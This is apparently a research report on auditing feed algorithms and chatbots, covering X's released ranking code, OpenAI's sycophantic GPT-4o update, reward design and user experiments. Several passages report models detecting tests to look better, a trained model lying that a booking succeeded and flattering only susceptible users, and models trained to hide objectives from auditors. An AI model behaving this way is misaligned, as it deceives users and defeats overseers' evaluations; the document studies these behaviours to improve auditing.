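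The baseline for that figure is 26.0%, the overlap in websites when the researchers repeated a question in the web interface. Much of the mismatch is therefore ordinary variation between runs. The remaining gap still suggests that the API and the consumer product behave differently, though the researchers couldn't confirm that both used the same model. The API was more informative about the search process, since its records showed that a search returned about 37 pages per question, while the final answer cited about three.

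The shopping tests also used logged-out sessions with no history. This keeps the comparison clean but leaves out any effect of memory. Auditors of feeds routinely train their puppets before testing them, but most chatbot tests skip this step. An auditor could add it by using one account to discuss a failing business idea every day for a month, then asking the chatbot to assess the same plan from that account and from a fresh one. That would take much longer than sending prompts to an API, which is probably why few people do it.

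### Users who follow a script

An artificial user on TikTok only has to watch, like and scroll, so it can imitate a person fairly well. Imitating a chatbot user is harder because it requires writing realistic messages. The shopping questions had a median length of eight words, and the researchers kept the original spelling. Researchers' own prompts tend to be longer, tidier and more explicit about the danger.

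Longer conversations are even harder to test. If the user's messages are fixed in advance, the user never reacts to what the chatbot says. A chatbot might persuade a real person to call a friend in the fourth message, but the scripted user carries on with the delusion in the fifth, so the test understates how helpful the chatbot would have been. Having another language model play the user solves this problem. Anthropic did this in tests for its Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card. But the model playing the user may give in too easily, or write like an assistant pretending to be in despair. Researchers can check for these flaws by asking people to tell simulated conversations from ones donated by real users.

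The grader is often a language model too, and its mistakes can hide a change. Suppose a grader catches 80% of sycophantic answers and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If the true rate rises from 10% to 12%, the measured rate rises from 17.0% to 18.4%, which is 1.4 percentage points instead of two. Accuracy also depends on the topic. Bekavac and colleagues' SOAP software reached a kappa above 0.73 on unambiguous subjects, but it is usually ambiguous whether an answer is kind or merely flattering. A grader from the same company as the chatbot may also have learned to favor the same kind of answer.

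### Models that recognize tests

A feed's recommender is unlikely to treat a convincing artificial user differently from a person, but a language model can detect that a conversation looks like a test and behave better because of it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Models have become far more capable since then.

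Sycophancy tests are especially easy to spot because few real users present a series of increasingly bad opinions and wait for approval. In one such test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied, "I think you're testing me — seeing if I'll just validate whatever you say". Anthropic reported that similar remarks appeared in about 13% of the transcripts from one set of automated tests. The model may also have recognized tests without mentioning it.

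A worse model can look better if it recognizes tests. Suppose the old version flatters users in 10% of conversations and never recognizes a test. The new version flatters real users in 12% of conversations, but it recognizes 30% of the tests and doesn't flatter in those. The auditor will measure a drop from 10% to 8.4% (12% × 0.7) and report an improvement.

Outside auditors can make a model less likely to recognize a test by using real people's questions, ordinary typing errors and long uneventful stretches of conversation, but they can't rule recognition out. Anthropic suppressed patterns inside the model that were associated with recognizing a test, and in some cases the model then misbehaved more. Someone testing ChatGPT from outside can't run that experiment because it requires access to the model's internals.

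### How many conversations a test needs

Chatbots answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so an auditor needs enough conversations to tell a real change from chance. To compare two versions whose true rates of sycophantic answers are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of conversations needed for each version is approximately:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

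The 7.85 comes from two common choices, a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed and an 80% chance of detecting a real change (the test's power). For a rise from 10% to 12%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1056) / 0.0004, or about 3,800 conversations per version. The table shows how quickly this number changes.

| What the auditor wants to detect | Conversations per version |
|---|---|
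| A rise from 10% to 30% | about 60 |
| A rise from 43% to 53% | about 390 |
| A rise from 10% to 12% | about 3,800 |
| The same rise, with the imperfect grader described above | about 11,700 |

A small group of volunteers could therefore detect a dramatic failure in an afternoon, but detecting a slow drift takes automation. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5 falls in between. It found harmful response rates of 43% for GPT-4o and 53% for GPT-5. With 120 prompts per model, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 16% of the time if the models were equally harmful. That calculation treats the two sets of responses as independent, and a prompt-by-prompt comparison could be more sensitive.

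If a rare event occurs in a share *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* conversations is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For an event that occurs in 0.07% of conversations, an auditor needs about 4,300 of them for a 95% chance of seeing it once. That sample would contain three cases on average, enough to show that the problem exists but not to measure its rate precisely. Estimating the rate to within a fifth of its true value would take about 137,000 conversations.

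All these numbers apply only if the conversations are independent. An auditor who runs 38 scripts 100 times each also has 3,800 conversations, but they cover only 38 situations. If answers to the same script are even slightly similar, with a correlation of 0.1, the sample estimates the general rate only about as precisely as 350 independent conversations would. Writing more scripts is usually a better use of effort than rerunning the same ones. Using the same scripts for both versions also helps, because differences between scripts then largely cancel out.

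### What puppets can and can't show about a chatbot

Even a very large test measures how a chatbot treats the users its designers invented. To turn this into a rate among people, an auditor would have to know how often each kind of conversation occurs:

overall rate = sum over all kinds of conversation of (share of real conversations × failure rate in that kind)

Suppose half the scripts involve a crisis and half involve everyday questions, and the chatbot fails in 20% of the crises and 1% of the rest. Its overall failure rate in the test is then 10.5%. If only 0.15% of real conversations involve a crisis, the overall rate in real use is about 1.03%, so a headline that applied 10.5% to ChatGPT's users would overstate their rate about tenfold. The 20% failure rate in crises is more useful to a regulator than either overall rate, because it applies to the people most at risk.

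Haroon and colleagues blur the distinction in their audit of YouTube when they write that 32% of "users" encountered problematic recommendations. All of those users were puppets, and most people don't watch 100 political videos and then accept 20 suggestions in a row. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's 53% is likewise a rate among prompts it chose because they were dangerous. Tests with puppets can measure the failure rates in the formula, but the shares have to come from OpenAI or from real users' records.

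The basic design, in which two accounts differ in one respect, works unchanged for a chatbot. For example, an auditor can describe the same symptoms from a 13-year-old's account and from a 40-year-old's. The auditor has to run the test in the consumer product, repeat it enough times, record the date, and give some of the accounts a history. These requirements are expensive but feasible to meet, and under the DSA the Commission could run such tests itself, as it did with TikTok's feed.

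Tests with artificial users reveal little about how a chatbot affects a person over months. They can record that a chatbot discouraged a user from seeing friends, but not whether a real person would lose friends as a result. They also cannot show why a chatbot flatters its users.

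## Inspecting code, ranking weights and reward signals

To find out why a feed or chatbot behaves as it does, someone has to look at how the company built it. Outsiders know about Facebook's ranking changes mainly from leaks, but X has released much of its recommender's code. OpenAI has released nothing comparable for ChatGPT, although its account of one failed update explains a good deal about how it trains and chooses models.

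### Walking backwards through X's code

Bekavac and Mayer's audit, published in November 2026, covers the roughly 615,000 lines of code that X released in September 2025. The researchers started from the finished timeline and worked backwards. For each component that affects the timeline, they traced its inputs back until they reached either code they could read or something X had withheld. Reading all the code in order would have taken far too long and would still have missed the many settings that X keeps elsewhere.

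The researchers also checked whether each component was still in use. X had left three retired pipelines in the release, which refer to 36 settings that the release doesn't define. Without this check, the researchers would have reported 36 gaps that no longer affect anyone's feed.

They then graded each component by how much of it an outsider can inspect.

| Grade | What the auditor can see | Example from X |
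|---|---|---|
| I, fully inspectable | The logic and the values it uses | The rule that drops posts older than 48 hours |
| II, parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values X actually runs | The factor that lowers the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow |
| III, interface only | That the code calls another system, and what comes back | Grok's labels for each post |
| IV, opaque | Only a name | The list of "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes into people's feeds |

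The researchers found 13 "dead-ends," where running code depended on something missing from the release. The most important gap was the values of the ranking weights. The code contains 30 weights, all set to 0.0 by default, and X sets the real values elsewhere. With the defaults, every post would score zero. An auditor could therefore see which actions X predicts but not which ones it rewards.

X's treatment of its paid blue checkmark shows how a company can replace a readable rule with an unreadable one. In 2023, the code multiplied the scores of paying authors' posts by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. The 2025 code no longer applies that boost. Instead, the ranking model receives the checkmark as an input and may raise or lower a post's score because of it, but no one can tell from the code by how much. X could measure the effect by scoring the same posts with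 and without the checkmark, and Bekavac and Mayer suggest that researchers ask for this test under the DSA.

### What published weights reveal

CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* reports that some of Twitter's 2023 weights are known because Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, found them in a readme file. According to Bekavac and Mayer, a reply had 27 times the weight of a like, or 150 times if the post's author reacted to the reply.

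Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that X added its working weights to a newer repository on August 13, 2026. The release fills one of the 13 gaps that Bekavac and Mayer identified, but for a different version of the system from the one they audited. In the August weights, a reply counts 10 times as much as a like, and copying a post's link counts 40 times as much. The drop from 27 to 10 in the relative weight of a reply doesn't prove that X now values replies less, because a different model makes the predictions that the weights multiply.

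Small weights can be easy to underestimate. JOPR reports a weight of 0.004 for each second that X expects the user to spend on a post. If the model predicts plain seconds, ten seconds add 0.04 to the score, as much as an 8% chance of a like, and a minute adds as much as a 48% chance. Viewing time could therefore matter more than likes for many posts, even though its weight is less than a hundredth of a like's. To confirm this, an auditor would need the predictions for real posts as well as the weights.

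Outsiders also can't confirm that the code X publishes is the code it runs. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that Elon Musk promised in July 2026 to invite third parties to check this. The problem came up again in December, when X released code that checks, as it builds a feed, whether posts have been labeled as fishing for replies. X says that predicted replies don't count toward a labeled post's ranking. But Mick, a user who reads each release with Claude's help, found that the public code didn't include the last switch needed to put this into effect, and guesses that the switch is on.

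### What Grok's entry into ranking hides

In January 2026, X replaced many hand-built ranking features with predictions from a new model, according to PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets*. The readme file from X (2026) describes it as a "Grok-based transformer model" that ranks everything in the feed. An auditor could at least ask why X had chosen each of the old features, but more of the ranking now depends on patterns the model has learned from users' behavior. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* argued in 2023 that data matter much more than code, because two different algorithms trained on the same data behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets. Researchers quoted in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) complained that the code X released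 in January was of little use for understanding how X works.

In the 2025 code, Grok can also attach 13 annotations to each post, including one that classifies the post as politically left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, X uses this annotation only for metrics, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts this. However, the code can also log how many left-wing and right-wing posts each user saw. That logging is off by default, and the release doesn't show whether X has turned it on or what other systems do with the logs.

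Publishing Grok's prompts and parameters would help, but it would not make the labels reproducible. X generates each label once and stores it. An auditor who runs the same model on the same post may get a different label, and so also needs the stored labels. This problem is even bigger with chatbots, because such a model generates their entire output.

### What there is to inspect in a chatbot

Most parts of a feed's ranking system have a rough counterpart in how a company trains and selects its chatbot models, though a chatbot has no ranking formula.

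| In a feed | In a chatbot | What it could tell an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on predicted actions | Relative weights of the reward signals | How much users' approval counts compared with accuracy |
| The model that predicts actions | Reward models | Which features of an answer raise its score |
| Records of past likes and replies | Preference data and instructions to raters | Whose judgments the scores imitate, and what the company asked them to judge |
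| The main parameters in the terms and conditions | Published behavior rules, such as OpenAI's Model Spec | What the company says it wants |
| Metrics in tests of ranking changes | Metrics in A/B tests of new versions | What the company looks for when it chooses a version |

A reward model is a neural network that scores answers during training. To build one, a company typically shows people pairs of answers to the same prompt, asks them which is better, and adjusts the network until its scores fit their choices. The usual formula is

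chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose two answers are equally accurate, and raters choose the more flattering one 60% of the time. The reward model will then learn to score the flattering answer about 0.41 points higher, which is the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4. The few lines of code that do this are the same whether raters prefer flattery or dislike it. An auditor would learn much more from the raters' choices and instructions. A company that asks raters which answer the user would like best may end up with a very different chatbot from one that asks which answer would help the user most.

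Most of ChatGPT's reward signals belong in the lowest of Bekavac and Mayer's grades, because OpenAI has named them but has not released their code or weights.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's account of the withdrawn update is still the best public evidence of how reward signals can go wrong. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' ratings. Ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

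Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard tests on the new model in areas such as math, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests mostly covered users with bad intentions. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the company had not asked its expert testers to look for it. Some testers worried about the change in tone and style, and some said the model "felt" slightly off.

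OpenAI released a model with good metrics even though a few experienced people disliked it, and later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI began releasing the new version of GPT-4o on Thursday, April 24, and it reached all users on Friday. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Besides flattering people, the new model's responses validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt in response on Sunday, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" in its first explanation, which a user copied to the company's forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o / OpenAI News 2025* (2025).

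OpenAI had all the access an auditor could want, yet it said only that each change "may have played a part". Even with complete records, it is hard to tell which of several simultaneous changes caused a new behavior. OpenAI also wrote the account itself, and it had an interest in presenting the problem as a mistake in weighing evidence rather than a result of wanting people to come back.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases, to block a release over behavior problems even when the A/B tests look good, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It has at least partly followed through, for example by using a sycophancy score as a reward signal for GPT-5, though the system card does not give the signal's weight. The embedded assessors that OpenAI has agreed to host could examine such weights if their agreements cover them.

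### When flattery wins

A simple model of training shows why the weight is so important. Suppose each answer gets the score

score = quality + *w* × chance of a thumbs-up

where *w* is the weight on users' approval. A candid answer has a quality of 0.8 and a 60% chance of a thumbs-up. A flattering answer has a quality of 0.6 and an 85% chance.

| Weight on approval (*w*) | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Higher score |
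|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Candid |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.025 | Candid |
| 0.8 | 1.28 | 1.28 | Tie |
| 1 | 1.40 | 1.45 | Flattering |

Flattery lowers quality by 0.2 and raises approval by 0.25, so it earns a higher reward once *w*, the weight on approval, exceeds 0.2/0.25, or 0.8. This threshold varies by question. For feedback on a poem, flattery might lower quality by only 0.05 for the same gain in approval, making the threshold 0.2. For a question about a drug dose, it might lower quality by 0.5 and raise approval by 0.1, making the threshold 5. A company that sets *w* at 0.5 would then get a model that flatters poets but answers candidly about drug doses. If its tests contain many factual questions and few poems, the overall results will look fine despite the flattery.

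In this model, two changes can also be harmless alone and harmful together. Suppose quality has its own weight, which starts at 1. If the company only adds approval with a weight of 0.7, or only lowers the weight on quality to 0.8, the candid answer still scores higher. If it does both, the candid answer scores 0.64 + 0.42 = 1.06 and the flattering one scores 0.48 + 0.595 = 1.075. Something like this may have happened in April 2025, though OpenAI hasn't published the numbers that would confirm it.

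### Training a model to please its users

Five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what such a reward can do when it dominates training. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies. After each round, they trained the model to give more replies like the highly rated ones and fewer like the poorly rated ones, then collected new conversations.

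The study tested a model in four situations. In one, users talked about problems such as a temptation to take drugs and gave good ratings when the model supported the temptation, so it learned to do that. In another, a user asked for help booking a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that only the model could see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had worked or to talk the user out of the trip. In the other two situations, the model played down the dangers of risky choices and agreed with extreme political opinions.

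The researchers repeated the first experiment with only 2% of users rewarding harmful encouragement. The model learned to give that 2% harmful encouragement and gave the others appropriate advice. This makes the results more worrying than if they had depended on everyone being easily swayed.

An example with invented numbers shows why training favors flattering only the users who reward it. Suppose 98% of users give a candid answer a thumbs-up 60% of the time and a flattering one 50% of the time. The other 2% give a candid answer a thumbs-up 30% of the time and a flattering one 95% of the time. A model that is candid with everyone gets a thumbs-up in 59.4% of conversations, and a model that flatters everyone gets 50.9%. A model that can tell the groups apart and flatters only the 2% gets 60.7%, which would look like a small improvement in an A/B test.

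The obvious remedies worked poorly. Williams and colleagues mixed in ordinary safety training, up to 75% of the data, with little effect on the harmful advice. They also had a second model remove problematic conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking experiment it replaced lies with subtler attempts to discourage the user from booking. Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity were little help in detecting the problem, because scores often hardly changed. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores were no different from the original model's. The models with extra safety data even scored better than before.

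Language models playing users differ from real users, and an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 is a weak stand-in for today's chatbots. Models of up to 27 billion parameters gave similar results, but the experiments still can't be used to predict how often a commercial chatbot would behave this way. The effects should also be weaker when a company combines users' ratings with many other signals. The finding about benchmarks is harder to dismiss, because it shows that a model can pass general tests while treating a small group badly.

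### "Main parameters" and an option without profiling

The disclosure duty in Article 27 doesn't bind ChatGPT as a search engine, but lawmakers could extend it. They would have to define which criteria are "most significant". Solarova and colleagues note that the DSA leaves this definition to platforms and auditors.

A chatbot's main parameters would fall into two groups. The first is whatever shapes a particular reply, such as the system prompt, the user's location and memories from earlier chats. The second is the reward signals and launch metrics that shaped the model. A useful statement about the second group would cover whether users' ratings affect training, roughly how much they count compared with accuracy, and whether return visits affect which version is chosen. In April 2025, a bare statement that "we learn from your feedback" would have been true but would have given users no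 warning.

The explanation also has to come from the company's records. Solarova and colleagues cite research on TikTok, which gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. A chatbot can explain itself much more fluently, which may make the problem worse. When Williams and colleagues asked their models about harmful replies, the models reliably defended the replies as harmless.

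For a chatbot, the natural equivalent of Article 38's non-profiling option is a mode that ignores memory, past chats and any stored profile. Testers could check this mode with the two-account method they use for feeds.

But a chatbot can infer a lot about someone from the current conversation. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the model identified susceptible users from background details, even when nothing stated outright that they were gullible. A user who writes "you're the only one I can talk to" can reveal as much in that sentence as months of stored chats would. This kind of profiling can't be switched off, because a chatbot could hardly be useful if it ignored what the user had just written.

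Turning off memory also doesn't change how OpenAI trained the model. In April 2025, a user without memory would still have talked to a model trained with thumbs-up ratings. A closer equivalent to an alternative feed would be a second model trained without users' ratings, which OpenAI could offer but Article 38 wouldn't require.

### Searching a model for a hidden objective

Auditors with access to the model might be able to find its objective without relying on the company's records. Researchers test this on models with a known flaw, because otherwise they couldn't tell whether the auditors were right.

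In a 2025 exercise by Anthropic, researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models and to hide this, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams could examine the model's parameters and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts, and it failed. This suggests that such access matters a lot, but only one team lacked it, so the difference could also be due to that team's skill or luck.

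Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made the exercise repeatable by replacing the human teams with an AI agent. They trained 56 versions of a Llama model to have one of 14 hidden behaviors each, then trained them not to admit to it. Several of these behaviors resemble the concerns about chatbots, including constant flattery, deferring to users who are wrong and trying to make users emotionally attached. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. After each investigation it could name ten suspected behaviors, and the researchers counted a success if any of them was right.

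| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat, including system prompts | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a tool that pushes the model's internal activity toward honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus many automatically written openings that the model must continue as its own answer | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus many automatically written texts that the model must continue outside the chat format | 58.0% |

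Tools that look inside the model did worse than the best tools that only feed it text. The 2025 exercise measured something slightly different, which may explain why its result seems to contradict this one. The best text tools still require special access, because they write part of the model's reply or bypass the chat format, which a ChatGPT user can't do. The agent in the first row comes closest to what an outsider can do, but even it could write its own system prompts.

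With ordinary chat, the agent reliably detected flattery and attempts at emotional bonding, because these appeared in everyday replies. It detected another form of sycophancy, deferring to users who were wrong, in only 17 of 64 attempts. With summaries of longer test conversations, it detected this in 41 of 64.

Results also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Across all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest kind of training and 22.2% with the hardest. The agent often failed even when it had the right clue. In one case, the summaries described a model that became steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation, and the agent mistook this for sycophancy. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that they planted each behavior through narrow extra training, which may leave clearer traces than a tendency that develops gradually in ordinary training.

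*How to train your model organism* (2026) points to another limit. An AI auditor investigated models with planted biases, and when it could only talk to them, its success had a correlation of 0.79 with how often they stated the bias. An auditor limited to conversation may therefore do well mainly with models that state their biases. The models in Williams and colleagues' experiments did state their reasoning, but they almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

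### Can anyone verify a stated target?

The backwards trace through X's code would work for a chatbot with little change if the auditor had access to the company's records. Starting from a flattering reply, the auditor would ask which version wrote it and with what system prompt and memories, then why the company released that version, which reward signals it had used in training and where the preference data came from. The auditor would report each point where a missing record stopped the trace. For GPT-4o, this would have turned up the new thumbs-up signal, but not proof that it caused the flattery.

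An auditor can test the effect of a weight in X's formula by changing it and recalculating, but testing the effect of a reward signal on an assistant requires the company to train the model again. OpenAI could train two copies from the same starting point, one with users' ratings and one without, and compare how much each flatters people. This would be expensive, and testing every combination of signals would soon become impractical, since ten signals that can each be on or off give 1,024 possible models. But for one or two suspicious signals, it would provide the most direct evidence available.

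Records can only partly confirm OpenAI's promise not to optimize for needless time on the site. An auditor would have good reason to doubt it if a reward signal counted minutes or return visits, or if those numbers influenced which version OpenAI chose. If neither happened, the model could still have learned habits that keep people talking, because users may give a thumbs-up to the same warmth that brings them back.

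No method can yet close that gap by examining the trained model. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has a hidden tendency to foster dependence, and searches for it with a tool that finds such tendencies 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 15%. With a detection rate of 22%, like the average for the hardest models in AuditBench, the chance falls only to 25%. An auditor can therefore show that a company has broken its promise, but a clean result is fairly weak evidence that the company has kept it. Auditors who report a clean result should at least include how often the same tools find a planted flaw.

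## Randomized experiments on users

Even complete training records wouldn't show what a chatbot does to the people who talk to it. Comparing how lonely heavy and light users are doesn't show it either, because the comparison mixes two things together:

observed difference = effect of heavy use + difference that would have existed anyway

Suppose heavy users of a chatbot average 2.6 on a loneliness scale and light users average 2.2 (the figures are invented). If the heavy users would have scored 2.5 with light use, heavy use explains only 0.1 of the 0.4-point gap. The other 0.3 comes from differences between the people in the two groups. A survey can't measure the 2.5, because nobody observes the same people using the chatbot both heavily and lightly. Researchers can adjust for age, income and other traits, but only those they have measured. If a coin toss decides who gets which version of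 a product, these differences between the groups are zero on average, because the toss can't depend on how lonely someone is or on anything else about them.

### The 2020 election studies on Facebook and Instagram

Meta worked with outside academics on large experiments around the 2020 US election. Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or logistical reasons and couldn't censor findings, according to UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*.

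Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a feed that showed the newest posts first and compared them with users who kept the normal algorithm. Over three months, people with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds and the share of uncivil content fell by almost half, as Iyer (2023) summarizes in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. Yet the researchers found no significant change in political knowledge or affective polarization (hostility toward the opposing party).

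In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) left the algorithm on but moved posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups further down the feed. Among 23,377 users, this cut the share of such content from 53.7% to 36.2% for three months. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably. In another experiment, removing reshared posts cut untrustworthy news from 6.2% to 2.5% of what people saw, again without a measurable effect on polarization.

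How much these null results rule out depends on their precision. Nyhan and colleagues could exclude effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. If people's ratings of the other party on a 100-degree "feeling thermometer" have a standard deviation of 20 degrees, shifts smaller than 2.4 degrees remain possible. The chronological feed experiment was more precise and could detect effects of about 0.03 standard deviations, or 0.6 degrees on the same assumption.

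Three months is also a short time to change anyone's politics. Joshua Tucker, who helped lead the project, told Marketplace that a two-year experiment might have produced different results. The volunteers were unusual too. Only 1.3% of the people who saw the invitation agreed to take part, and those who kept their normal feed in the reshares experiment spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average American monthly user. The researchers weighted their results to correct for such differences, but they couldn't correct for traits they didn't measure.

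Michael Wagner, the professor who evaluated the collaboration as its rapporteur, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

### A control group that changed

During the experiment, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's normal algorithm to limit misinformation about voter fraud. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that Guess and colleagues did not report these changes. The experiment therefore compared people who had the chronological feed with people who had a temporarily altered algorithm.

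Guess and colleagues reported 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. In separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% around the same time. If the emergency changes caused that whole drop, and if the two datasets are comparable, the ordinary algorithm would have shown 0.591/0.76, or 78%, as much untrustworthy content as the chronological feed, a reduction of 22% rather than 41%. This correction is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the periods don't match exactly.

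*Science*, which had published the experiment, added an editorial about these concerns. Its editor in chief said no correction was warranted, and Meta said it had been transparent with the researchers, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. The experiment shows only that polarization differed little between a chronological feed and Facebook's algorithm with the settings it used for the election. The ordinary algorithm could have had a larger effect.

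A long trial of a chatbot would face the same problem, because the company may release a new model partway through. GPT-4o was updated often enough that a three-month trial would probably have included at least one update.

### Engagement and what people say they want

A feed may keep people on a platform without showing them what they want to see. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) measured this gap with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, the researchers collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten newest from accounts the user followed. The user then rated all the tweets in random order. The study compares both selections for the same person, but it can't show lasting effects because nobody was assigned to one feed for any length of time.

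The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and made readers feel worse about the other political side, by 0.17. Users wanted the algorithm's tweets only slightly more, by 0.06, and wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18. Twitter's own A/B tests had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. The researchers had expected it to make readers happier and less angry, because tests that reward return visits should favor feeds people enjoy. Readers did feel a little happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

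The researchers then reranked each user's roughly 20 tweets by whether the user wanted to see more like them. This reduced anger and partisanship, but mainly by removing tweets from the other side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. Stated preferences are therefore better than engagement in some ways, but they don't measure what is good for people.

### Changing X's feed from outside

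*Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, 2025) explains that experiments on a platform's features usually need the platform's collaboration, which it rarely gives. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues avoided needing X's collaboration by writing a browser extension. When a participant opened X, the extension intercepted the feed and sent it to the researchers' server. A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. The server then returned a reordered feed. The whole process took about three seconds.

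The study lasted ten days in the summer of 2024 and made no changes for the first three. Of the 1,256 people who finished, 727 were in an experiment that pushed flagged posts down for half of them, and 529 were in a parallel experiment that added such posts for half.

Seeing fewer of these posts warmed people's feelings toward the other party by 2.11 degrees on the 100-degree thermometer, and seeing more cooled them by 2.48. Both 95% confidence intervals only just exclude zero. The researchers equate these shifts with about three years of change in American polarization, but they measured feelings the day after the experiment, so the effects may have faded soon afterwards. Most participants noticed no change in their feeds.

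The reordering also changed how angry and sad people felt while scrolling, but it had no detectable effect on visits, likes, reposts or time spent. If X had run the same experiment and recorded only engagement, it would have concluded that the two versions were equivalent.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) used an even simpler method. X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, so in the summer of 2023 the researchers paid 4,965 American users to stay on a randomly chosen one for about seven weeks. Among the 1,206 participants who had been using the chronological feed, this tested the effect of switching the algorithm on, and among the other 3,759, the effect of switching it off. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

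| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching the algorithm off had no statistically significant effects, even though that group was three times as large. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing after it was gone. Instead, people who choose a chronological feed may react differently to an algorithm. If the first explanation is right, the 2020 experiments, which removed an algorithm people had used for years, could have missed effects that had already become permanent.

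Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on polarization from switching users between X's two feeds, which changed the political mix by only a few percentage points. Piccardi and colleagues did find an effect, but they tested something different, an extension that removed about 91% of hostile posts. X has since rebuilt its ranking around Grok, so neither result necessarily describes the current feed.

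### A month with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the longest of the main chatbot experiments, a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics, which made nine groups.

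With time spent held constant, both voices were associated with slightly less loneliness and emotional dependence than text. The coefficients for dependence, measured on a five-point scale, were −0.07 for the neutral voice and −0.11 for the engaging one. Personal topics were associated with slightly more loneliness than free choice of topic (0.03 on a four-point scale) but less dependence (−0.06).

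Adjusting for time is a problem because the voices also made people talk longer. Users averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with the engaging voice. If longer use causes dependence, the adjustment removes part of the engaging voice's effect. The adjusted figures compare people who talked for the same amount of time, but a regulator would also want to know the total effect of giving someone the engaging voice.

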